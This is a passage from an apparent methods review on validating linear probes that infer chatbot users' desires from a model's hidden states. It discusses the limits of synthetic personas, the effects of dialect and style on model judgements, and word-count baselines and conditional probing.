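This pattern supports both probes. The bold values are well above zero, and each is higher than the other cross-method correlations in its row and column. They are also higher than the correlations between different desires measured by the same method, such as the 0.22 between the two survey ratings. Campbell and Fiske's remaining criterion is that the traits should be related in the same way whichever methods one compares, and comfort and help are weakly and positively related throughout.

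Now suppose that another pair of probes, tested on the same people, mostly detects how upset a message sounds:

| | Comfort, survey | Help, survey | Comfort, choice | Help, choice | Comfort, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort, probe | **0.29** | 0.19 | **0.25** | 0.17 | |
| Help, probe | 0.29 | **0.19** | 0.25 | **0.17** | 0.64 |

The table shows that the two probes correlate 0.64 with each other, far more than either does with the desire it is named after. The help probe even predicts the wish for comfort better than the wish for help. This is a shared method effect, meaning the scores agree because the same kind of instrument produced them. A researcher who tested only the comfort probe against the survey would miss this and might well publish the correlation of 0.29.

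Such effects are common in psychology. In one study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Results were better in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and were rated by teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness, more than nearly all the correlations between different traits, but only 0.14 for "unshakable poise".

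The methods need to be as independent as possible. If a researcher trains a probe on survey answers, it may learn to predict who gives high ratings to everything, which would inflate its agreement with the survey. Its correlation with choices is then the more trustworthy test.

When a survey and a choice disagree only because both are noisy, the validator doesn't have to decide which is right. If the survey, the choice and the probe have nothing in common except the desire, their three correlations are enough to estimate how well the probe tracks it:

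corr(probe, desire) = √(r_probe,survey × r_probe,choice / r_survey,choice)

For the comfort probe in the larger table, this is √(0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56) = 0.60. Rearranging the formula gives 0.80 for the survey and 0.70 for the choice. An equally weighted average of the survey and the choice would have a correlation of about 0.85 with the desire, so it is a better label than either alone.

Averaging the labels makes no sense if what people ask for differs systematically from what they choose. If people reliably ask for frankness but reliably pick comfort, both preferences are worth predicting, and a label halfway between them describes neither. The validator should then keep both labels and report the probe's score against each.

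Dropping everyone whose labels disagree leaves the easy cases and can change the result. Park and colleagues tested whether their interview-based simulations relied on stereotypes by comparing them with predictions made only from age, gender, race and politics. Over all the answers, the simulations agreed with these predictions about 3 percentage points more often than with the person. When the researchers kept only answers that people had given both times, the simulations agreed with the person 1.5 points more often than with the predictions.

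## What synthetic personas can and cannot establish

Retests, private notes and choices with real stakes are slow and expensive ways to label messages, so most researchers who train probes of chatbot users work with invented users, called synthetic personas, instead. They tell a language model which attributes or wants to have, let it write the user's side of a conversation, and record the instruction as the label.

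To study the wedding question, a researcher could within an hour generate 500 messages from personas that want comfort and 500 from personas that want a verdict. There would be no participants whose privacy needed protecting, and the researcher would already know what each persona wanted, having decided it in advance.

The label on message 212 records an instruction to a language model, not a real person's desire. A probe that predicts the label has learned how that model carries out the instruction.

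### What an assigned label teaches a probe

For a persona, an assigned want Z takes the place of the person's desire W at the start of the chain:

Z → X → h(X) → output

A probe trained on messages from synthetic personas estimates the probability that a persona was assigned desire Z, given its message. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how often the writing model produces such a message when instructed to express each desire. For real users, the probability depends on how often people with each desire write such a message, and the two rates need not match.

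Suppose that these are the shares of wedding messages that mention feeling awful (the numbers are invented):

| Who writes the message | Among those who want comfort | Among those who want a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic personas | 90% | 5% |
| Real people | 50% | 35% |

If the two wants are equally common, a probe that outputs "comfort" whenever a message mentions feeling awful is right for 92.5 per cent of personas and 57.5 per cent of people. It will also be overconfident about people. Among personas that mention feeling awful, 95 per cent want comfort, so training teaches the probe to output a probability of about 0.95, but the correct figure for people is 0.59. Adding ten thousand more personas would not fix this, because about 95 per cent of those that mention feeling awful would still want comfort.

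Personas also lack most of what makes real desires hard to label. By construction, each has one desire, keeps it throughout the conversation and cannot misreport it.

### Role-played users and the 2024 dashboard

Work of this kind usually starts from a study by Chen and colleagues. They found no suitable collection of real conversations labeled with users' demographics, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations for users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. One instruction, for example, stated that the user was male and asked for a conversation that reflected his gender. This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each.

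To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 classify the invented users from their conversations. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B. "Reading" probes are trained on hidden states from the end of the appended sentence about the user. "Control" probes, which are meant for steering, are trained on those from the end of the user's last message.

| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy |
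| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 4 | 4,000 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 2,400 | 93% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 3 | 4,500 | not reported | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 3,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The accuracies are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that scored best on the same held-out fifth of the conversations. The control probes were less accurate than the reading probes but steered the model better. They changed its answers as intended on 93 to 100 per cent of test questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 80 to 93 per cent for the reading probes.

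GPT-4's agreement with the labels shows that the conversations convey the assigned attribute to another language model, but not that real adolescents or real rich people write like this. The age probe matched the labels more often than GPT-4 did, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. GPT-4 mostly disagreed with the labels about neighbouring groups, such as children under 13 and adolescents. The probe plausibly did better because it had thousands of examples from the same two writing models, so it could learn how those models distinguish such groups. Real 12-year-olds and 13-year-olds may not differ in that way. Garg later found that the wording of the users' messages predicts the labels almost as well as the probes do.

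The model that writes the conversations sometimes misrepresents a group in obvious ways. Chen and colleagues removed a non-binary gender category partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. They noticed this mistake because it was obvious, but conversations with a subtler one would have stayed in the data, with their labels treated as correct.

The researchers also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. A dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78 per cent of the time on average. The researchers did not collect socioeconomic status, so they could not check that probe's readings in the same way.

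The 78 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women. The probes were also more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent), averaged over all turns.

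One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the model's behavior. The study therefore gives some support to the probes as readings of the model's belief about the user. It did not test desires, because the researchers chose the tasks and the dashboard had no reading for what a participant hoped to get from the answer.

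### When a stereotype outweighs what the user has stated

In Chen and colleagues' data, the model that role-plays the user usually conveys the user's gender or class through stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that this makes it impossible to isolate the stereotypes' effect. They replaced the model with templates. The user's opening message either states an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gives no such information. The user then makes six requests for advice, each about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. These items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as beer for men.

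The researchers ran 14,000 of these conversations on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the opening messages alone, with an extra category for "no information". The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. The researchers then applied the probes to later parts of the conversations.

When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe on the Gemma model labelled them "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the items were neutral. On Llama, the shares were 24.6 per cent and zero.

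Stating an identity made the probes more accurate, but stereotypes often still outweighed it. When users said they were white or non-binary and then mentioned items associated with another group, the probe on Gemma output that other group in more than half of the conversations and the stated one in fewer than 40 per cent. The probe on Llama was much less affected, though it output the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations where the stereotypes conflicted with the stated gender.

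Either the model's belief changed or the probe misread it, and there is evidence of both. After gender stereotypes appeared in the conversation, Gemma's answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice or a story, mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points, which suggests a real change in belief. But the probes on Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child" during conversations about neutral items, where a real change in belief seems unlikely. A perfect score on opening messages did not carry over to the next few turns of conversations built from the same templates.

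A desire probe could fail in the same way. Suppose the wedding writer begins with "tell me straight" and then spends six turns describing their guilt. The probe may output "comfort" by the end because guilt is stereotypical of people who want comfort. With an invented user, the researcher can stipulate that the desire never changed and count this output as an error. A real person may have begun to want comfort by the sixth turn, so the researcher would have to ask them.

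The templates also can't show how common such errors are, because Neplenbroek and colleagues decided how often a user's statement and interests would conflict. In real conversations, the two may usually agree.

### From explicit cues to natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on artificial cues work on natural conversations. Their own method, Belief Self-Distillation, takes its labels from the model. They show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, emotional state, and whether the user seeks truth or confirmation. They reword the questions, rotate the options, and average the answers to get a probability distribution for each attribute.

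Next, they use two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. One copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A compresses its hidden state h into a vector v of 128 numbers. The other copy sees only the question about the user, and a matrix B adds v to its hidden state h_q:

v = A·h

h_q′ = h_q + B·v

Training adjusts A and B to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from b to the second copy's answers, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about that user beyond a default guess must have come through v.

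For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary linear probes on explicit cues. They put declarations in front of unrelated tasks to make 15,000 examples. In one, the user mentions being short of money and then asks why people have to file tax returns. The researchers scored all the probes by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and then averages over categories, so a probe can't score well by always giving the commonest answer. Guessing scores about 0.34. These are the ranges across three models:

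| What the linear probe learned from | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Hidden states, the model's beliefs in natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| The compressed vector v, the same beliefs | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the probes generalize, because the probes had seen every test cue during training. Each category had only four fixed declarations, and the test set used new tasks but repeated those declarations. On natural conversations, the same probes did barely better than guessing.

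Some of that drop may be due to how common each category is. For example, Llama classified 94 per cent of the users in natural conversations as university-educated, so a probe trained on a more even mix would output "school" too often. AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks cases, was 0.65 to 0.66 for the probes trained on explicit cues and 0.91 to 0.92 for those trained on beliefs (chance is 0.5). The probes therefore learned something useful from the explicit cues, but not much.

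"Natural" is also a loose description. Holmov and colleagues drew about 27,000 conversations from a collection of real chats, but they also included 31,000 adversarial prompts chosen to cover attributes such as hostile intent.

In the table's explicit-cue column, the correct answer is the declaration that the researchers inserted. In the natural-conversation column, it is the model's own most probable answer about the user. Neither column measures whether a probe is right about real people. Nobody recorded the income or mood of the people who wrote the real chats, so a probe could score 1.00 in both columns and be wrong about most of them. The attribute closest to the wedding writer's desire is whether the user seeks truth or confirmation, and its label is also the model's guess.

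### How simulated users differ from people

More lifelike personas might narrow the gap. Two recent studies measured how lifelike current ones are using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer. Both studies replaced the simulated customer with real people who were given the same instructions.

In Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people completed the same 165 tasks as 31 simulators. The researchers combined six kinds of similarity into an index from 0 to 100, covering style, behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in these ways, among others:

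| Share of the customer's turns | GPT-4o | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all the details at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated one supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. This is probably the most serious difference for a desire probe. If personas volunteer what they want and people don't, the synthetic messages have a higher input ceiling, and no probe could score as well on real messages as on synthetic ones.

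*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people, and used polite wording about twice as often. The simulation also matched some groups less well than others. Averaged over levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people differed by 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who speak Standard American English and by 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. A probe trained on personas could therefore be less accurate for some groups, and its average accuracy across all groups would hide this.

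Better prompts only partly help. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some badly matched groups by telling the simulated customers to be less polite. But in a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Both studies used simulators older than the best models of late 2026, although, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

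Even the human participants in these studies were acting, because the researchers told them what to want, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Giving everyone the same goal makes it fair to compare their behaviour. But someone who has really lost money on a flight probably behaves less like a simulator than a paid participant does, so the studies may understate the gap between simulators and real customers.

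A simulator fine-tuned on real conversations reflects the people in that collection. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, fine-tuned copies of one base model on seven collections of chatbot conversations. They gave pairs of these simulated users the same assistant to talk to and the same goals, taken from a third collection. A linear classifier could tell which of the two had produced a conversation with 62.9 to 91.5 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. A classifier trained only on the real conversations could also tell the simulated users apart, with 59.3 to 75.1 per cent accuracy, so the simulated users had inherited real differences between the collections.

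Balancing the topics would not remove these signatures. When Suh and Chang matched pairs of the original collections on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

The differences also affected results. On one set of 100 maths problems, the same assistant solved 9.6 per cent with one simulated user and 26.8 per cent with another. Suh and Chang did not study desires, but their result suggests that if a researcher takes comfort-seeking personas from one simulator and verdict-seeking personas from another, a probe can score well by recognising the simulator rather than the desire.

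### Characters in stories

Researchers have also decoded the mental states of people in stories and scripted tasks. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a story's protagonist would consider a statement true, and whether someone who knows all the facts would. More recent work has also decoded desires.

*COSTOM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses negotiation dialogues in which two speakers divide food, water and firewood. The dataset records whether each speaker's desire for each item is high, medium or low. The paper runs a dialogue through one copy of a language model, inserts the hidden states from one layer into a second copy, and asks that copy what the speakers wanted. With Llama-3-8B, the second copy was right about the first speaker's desires 41 per cent of the time when given hidden states from layer 2, but 2 per cent when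 given those from layer 24.

Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode most of the information about mental states. But hidden states in the first few layers are still close to the words, so the second copy may be processing the dialogue again and inferring the answer itself. Hidden states from layer 24 may contain the answer in a form that the second copy can't use.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 100 short stories for each of several conditions, one of which concerns characters' desires. The study looked for the parts of a model that respond differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, in order to find out whether models use the same internal mechanisms to reason about minds and to understand implied meaning. Invented characters are adequate for that purpose.

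As evidence about reading real people, though, a story character has the same limits as a synthetic persona. If the author writes that Anna wants the firewood, she wants it, and no fact outside the text could make that label wrong. The author has also usually made sure that a careful reader can work out what she wants. A real person, such as the writer of the wedding message, has a desire whether or not the message reveals it, and can object when a probe gets it wrong.

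### What invented users are good for

Synthetic personas are useful for debugging because the researcher knows what score a correct experiment should produce. If every comfort-seeking persona writes "please be gentle" and no other persona does, a probe score far below 100 per cent points to a fault, such as reading the wrong token or pairing messages with the wrong labels.

One check is to assign each persona a want at random after the model has written the messages. The messages then contain no information about the wants, so a probe should be right about half the time. If it scores 70 per cent, information about the labels is leaking into the test, probably because messages from the same persona, which all share a label, are in both the training and test data.

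Invented users also allow contrasts that real people can't provide, since nobody naturally sends the same message twice with one clause changed. In Kwon's birdhouse messages, the senders who wanted criticism gave an instruction ("be blunt") and the proud ones did not, so the probe might have detected only the instruction. Kwon therefore made a version in which the messages differed only in what they asked for, and the probe still distinguished them. A researcher could also have personas ask for a verdict in a pleading tone and for comfort in a brisk one, to test whether the probe responds to the request or the tone.

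If several models wrote the personas, the researcher can also train the probe on one model's personas and test it on another's. If accuracy collapses, the probe mostly learned the first model's writing habits. Chen and colleagues pooled the conversations from their two writing models before training, so their accuracies can't show whether this happened.

Personas can also serve as a first test before a researcher recruits anyone. A probe that can't distinguish "please just comfort me" from "tell me whether I was wrong" is not ready for people who don't say what they want. The pass mark should be clearly above chance but not close to perfect. In Holmov and colleagues' experiment, the probes that worked best on natural conversations scored only 0.58 to 0.72 on explicit cues, so with a pass mark of 0.95 the researchers would have rejected them and kept the probes that failed on natural conversations.

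Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers testing AI agents use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks, and report whether the ranking holds. A researcher with a hundred combinations of layer, token position and penalty could use personas to cut them to five, then score those five against labels from real people. If the combination that did best on personas comes last on people, the researcher should go by the results from people.

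## Testing whether the probe reads wording instead of desire

Even with labels from real people, a probe can score well just by learning how people who want comfort usually write. It will then be wrong about anyone who wants a verdict but writes like someone who wants comfort.

### How wording comes to predict a label

Wording can correlate with a desire for several reasons. The desire may shape the message, since someone who wants comfort is more likely to describe how they feel. Something else may shape both the desire and the wording, such as a bad day, or an upbringing that taught the person to apologise before asking for anything. The correlation may also come from how the researcher collected the messages. If the people who want comfort came from a bereavement forum and those who want a verdict came from a forum about bad behaviour, the word "funeral" will predict comfort in that dataset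 but may not in messages collected elsewhere. Politeness, dialect and genre can predict labels for the same reasons.

Training a probe doesn't separate these cases, because logistic regression gives weight to anything that lowers the loss. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this with classifiers trained for a task that didn't use a particular concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the task, a probe for it was right about half the time, as it should have been. When the researchers strengthened the correlation, the probe's accuracy rose, although the classifier still didn't use the concept.

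Suppose 100 people write about a wedding, half wanting comfort and half wanting a verdict, and 80 of them write in the usual tone for what they want. A probe that reads only tone is right about those 80 and wrong about the other 20. These errors may fall mostly on one group. If 90 per cent of native speakers but only 60 per cent of second-language speakers write in the usual tone, the probe has those same accuracies for the two groups.

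### How much dialect and style change a model's judgements

The best evidence on the size of such effects comes from experiments that change a text's wording but keep its meaning. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

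In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent if it was in standard English. In a second experiment, where the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. These figures include unmatched tweets, which can differ in topic as well as grammar, but the results for matched and unmatched tweets were broadly consistent.

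Newer models still show the effect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate dialect and standard versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and the gap for determination was below 0.2. The gaps were mostly larger when the models saw both versions together. Researchers comparing wordings should therefore give the model one version at a time.

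Effects averaged over many judgements can be much smaller. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how much each variety raised the probability of adjectives such as "unstable" or "messy" for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives became more probable by 0.18 standard deviations for African American English and 0.12 for Nigerian Pidgin. These effects were only modestly larger than those of a control that swapped trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. But the dialect effects were consistent in direction. When judging roommates, for example, all ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives.

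Real conversations also affect a model's later answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed conversations from PRISM before identical questions about medicine, law, salaries and other subjects. In some subjects, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Because the conversations also differed in topic, style may explain only part of these differences.

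All four studies measured what models assume about people or how models treat them, and none recorded what anyone wanted. They show that wording alone can change a model's judgement of a person, so the output of a probe for that judgement should change too. The output of a probe for desire should change only if the wording is evidence about what the person wants.

### A floor, a ceiling and the headroom between them

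Garg's method compares a probe's score with the text-only floor and with the input ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The simple predictor behind the floor sees only a limited description of the input, such as counts of its words and short strings of letters. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score U is the share of the headroom that the probe covers:

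U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with a U of 0 does no better than the simple predictor, while one with a U of 1 extracts all the information the input contains about the label.

If the label T is a number, all three scores are values of R², the share of the variation in T that a predictor explains. With O standing for the limited description, the floor is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

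Var(T | O) is the variance of T among inputs with the same description, and E averages it over descriptions. The ceiling has the same form, with the full input in place of O. Researchers can rarely compute either exactly, so they train several kinds of predictor and test the best one on held-out examples.

In Garg's reanalysis of Gurnee and Tegmark's map probes, for example, strings of two to four letters in a place's name alone predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61. The probe on the largest Llama 2 model reached 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77, so the probe captured much that spelling alone could not. For places in New York City, the spelling floor was 0.33 and the same probe scored 0.36, so U was only 0.04. Many of those names contain a borough or a number, so the probe's modest success there may not depend on a map at all.

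A smaller Llama 2 model scored 0.22 on New York, below the floor, and its U was −0.17. A negative U means the probe predicted the label less well than the simple predictor did. The hidden states almost always contain all the information in the text, but the probe may have been trained on the wrong layer or on too few examples, or the label may depend on a pattern that a weighted sum can't express. A negative U is no evidence that the model has derived anything beyond the wording.

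For labels that are categories, such as comfort or a verdict, Garg replaces R² with accuracy and leaves the formula unchanged. It needs no correction for chance, because subtracting the chance rate from all three scores wouldn't change the numerator or the denominator. If the floor is well below chance, Garg doesn't calculate U. The floor fell that low when a text classifier that had learned to recognise true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was tested on "x is smaller than y". It got every one wrong, because the clues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer.

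The ceiling is the hardest part to estimate. Garg sets it to 1 for most of the published language-model probes, which can only make a positive U smaller. A ceiling of 1 is far too high for desires, since people with different desires can send the same message. A validator can get a lower estimate by giving the full messages to the strongest available methods, such as a large model fine-tuned on the labels, and taking the best held-out score. The reliability limit is a safe upper estimate, because no method can score above it.

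Suppose the floor is 0.66, the probe scores 0.72, the best other method scores 0.76, and the reliability limit is 0.89. U is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 if the ceiling is 0.76, and 0.06 / 0.23 = 0.26 if the ceiling is 0.89. Reporting that U is between 0.26 and 0.60 is more honest than choosing one of these values.

### What the floor does to the user-attribute probes

Garg also calculated floors for Chen and colleagues' probes of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using the role-played conversations on which those probes were trained. The simple predictor was a linear classifier on weighted counts of single words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters. These are its accuracies beside those of the published reading probes:

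| Attribute | Floor, whole conversation | Floor, user's turns only | Floor, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's | Reading probe | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

U is calculated from the unrounded whole-conversation floor and a ceiling of 1. Each reading probe is within that floor's 95 per cent interval. The control probes, which Chen and colleagues used for steering, are all below the floor, with U from −0.09 to −1.17.

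Garg advises against relying on U here because the headroom for age is only about 0.02, so one more percentage point of accuracy would raise U by about 0.5. A direct comparison is clearer and shows that counting words and letters works about as well as reading the model's hidden states. Counts from the user's turns alone work equally well, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes.

The text classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg did not test the probes this way. If a probe's accuracy stayed near 0.95 while the classifier's fell to 0.76, that would be much better evidence of a user model than any of the published accuracies.

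Garg's reanalysis of probes for truth provides a precedent. A text classifier trained on statements comparing numbers was right 49 per cent of the time about statements translating Spanish words, no better than guessing. With the same training and test topics, the published probes were 97 per cent accurate.

Chen and colleagues' conversations were meant to reveal each attribute, so a word counter was bound to do well. Its high score leaves a probe almost no room to do better, so these results don't show that the model lacks a user model. Testing for one would need conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away.

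Some probes outperform word-count classifiers by a wide margin. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe for sentiment reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for a word-count classifier, which can't handle sarcasm or phrases like "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than a probe at recognising high-stakes conversations. The probe's advantage may be smaller for very short messages. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that averaging word vectors is enough to detect some concepts in texts of a few sentences, though it fails in longer ones.

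The floor also depends on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. Someone with 300 labels from real people will therefore get a low floor, partly because the word-count classifier has so few examples to learn from. The probe can legitimately benefit from the language model's training, but beating a badly trained word-count classifier doesn't show that the clue is absent from the words. Plotting both scores against the number of labels would show whether the gap narrows as labels are added.

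### Adding the hidden state to the words

Comparing the probe with the floor can also underrate the probe. Suppose word counts correctly predict 70 per cent of wedding writers' desires and the probe predicts 68 per cent, but they are right about different people. Word counts may do best with phrases like "be gentle", and the probe with sarcasm. Subtracting the word-count score from the probe's score gives −2 percentage points, even though the hidden state contains information that the word counts miss.

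*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training two probes. The first receives the baseline B (here, the word counts) followed by a row of zeros, and the second receives B followed by the hidden state h. The difference between their scores is what h adds. If the first probe predicts 70 per cent of desires and the second predicts 78 per cent, h adds 8 points.

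They measure the gain with a quantity called V-information, where V is the family of probes allowed, such as all linear ones. H_V(W | B) is the lowest average loss, −log p(W), that any probe in the family can reach from B. The gain is then

H_V(W | B) − H_V(W | B, h)

This gain, unlike a gain in ordinary mutual information, can be positive even if B includes the full text, because the model may have put the information into a form that a simple probe can use.

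Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech the last layer of ELMo, an older language model, adds to what the word vectors supply. The plain comparison gave 0.16 bits, and conditional probing gave 0.20.

Garg applied both methods to a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose discs change colour when a player traps them. A linear probe of the model's hidden state scored 0.745 at predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, while a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, scored 0.768. A probe given both sources scored 0.001 lower than the record alone, so in this case the hidden state added nothing that a linear probe could use.

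A conditional gain needs to be compared with the headroom, the largest gain available. In another of Garg's experiments, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states supplied about 95 per cent of the available gain both times, so the drop was not a failure of the model. A desire probe's gain could similarly halve from long to short messages just because short messages reveal less.

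### Is a word count too strict a test?

People express what they want in words. If someone writes "please just comfort me" and a probe outputs "comfort", it seems unreasonable to penalize the probe because a word counter would have produced the same answer. A test that gives no credit for the clearest evidence of a desire would exclude the cases where a probe is most likely to be right.

This objection is correct about some claims. A developer who says only that a system can tell what users want needs to beat a much lower standard, and it doesn't matter whether the system uses words, hidden states or both. But a developer who says that the *model* has worked out what the user wants is claiming more, and needs a probe that beats the words. The floor has to match the claim:

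| Claim | Floor the probe has to beat |
| --- | --- |
| The system can tell what people want from their messages | always giving the most common desire |
| The probe reads more than framing | a classifier that sees only ratings of tone, politeness, topic, genre, dialect and length |
| The model has worked out something that the words don't make obvious | word and character counts, with as many labels as the probe had |

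Where no single floor is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting several, each using more information than the last. The choice of floor can change the result a lot. A nonlinear probe of the Othello board covered 72 per cent of the headroom above a floor that used only the square and the move number, but 45 per cent above one that also used who had placed each disc.

Even for the most modest claim, the developer should report accuracy for untypical writers. One way to find them is to train the framing-only classifier from the second row and pick out the people it gets wrong. In the example of 100 wedding writers, it gets 20 wrong. A probe that is right about 76 of the 80 typical writers and 8 of these 20 has an overall accuracy of 84 per cent. That is only four points above the framing-only classifier, but the probe is right about 8 people whom that classifier gets wrong. Some of the 20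 will be there because their labels are wrong, so even an excellent probe won't match all 20 labels.

A probe can beat a floor without reading desire, since it might detect a subtle kind of framing, such as sarcasm, or the model's mistaken belief about the writer. A validator also needs messages in which the framing, the model's belief and the writer's actual desire don't match.

### Four designs with matched wording

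The following designs all start with a finished probe, and none of their messages should appear in its training data. For each message, the researcher needs a private report of what its author wanted and the model's revealed belief about the author. These are the results to expect:

| Design | Probe of framing | Probe of the model's belief | Probe of desire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same want, different wordings | output follows the wording | output changes only when the revealed belief does | output stays the same and matches the author's report |
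| Same wording, different wants | same output for everyone | same output for everyone | same output for everyone, unless earlier turns contain a clue |
| A want reported of someone else | outputs the other person's want | outputs whichever want the model attributes to the user | outputs the writer's own want |
| Paraphrase that removes style | accuracy falls to what topic alone can predict | output changes only when the revealed belief does | accuracy falls only as far as the input ceiling does |

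### The same want in different wordings

The researcher finds people who have skipped a family event, asks each one privately what they want from a reply, and lets them write a message in their own way. Each person then writes two more versions with the same facts and the same desire, perhaps one as if to a close friend late at night and one as if to a solicitor. Finally, each person confirms that they could have sent every version while wanting what they said they wanted. The group has to include both people who want comfort and people who want a verdict, or a probe that always outputs "verdict" could pass.

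A linear probe gives the log-odds that a person wants comfort as v·h + b, so the log-odds for two wordings differ by v·(h₁ − h₂). A difference of 1.5 would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.82. The researcher can compare this difference with the average gap in log-odds between people who want comfort and people who want a verdict when both write in the same style. If wording changes the log-odds more than desire does, the probe mostly measures wording.

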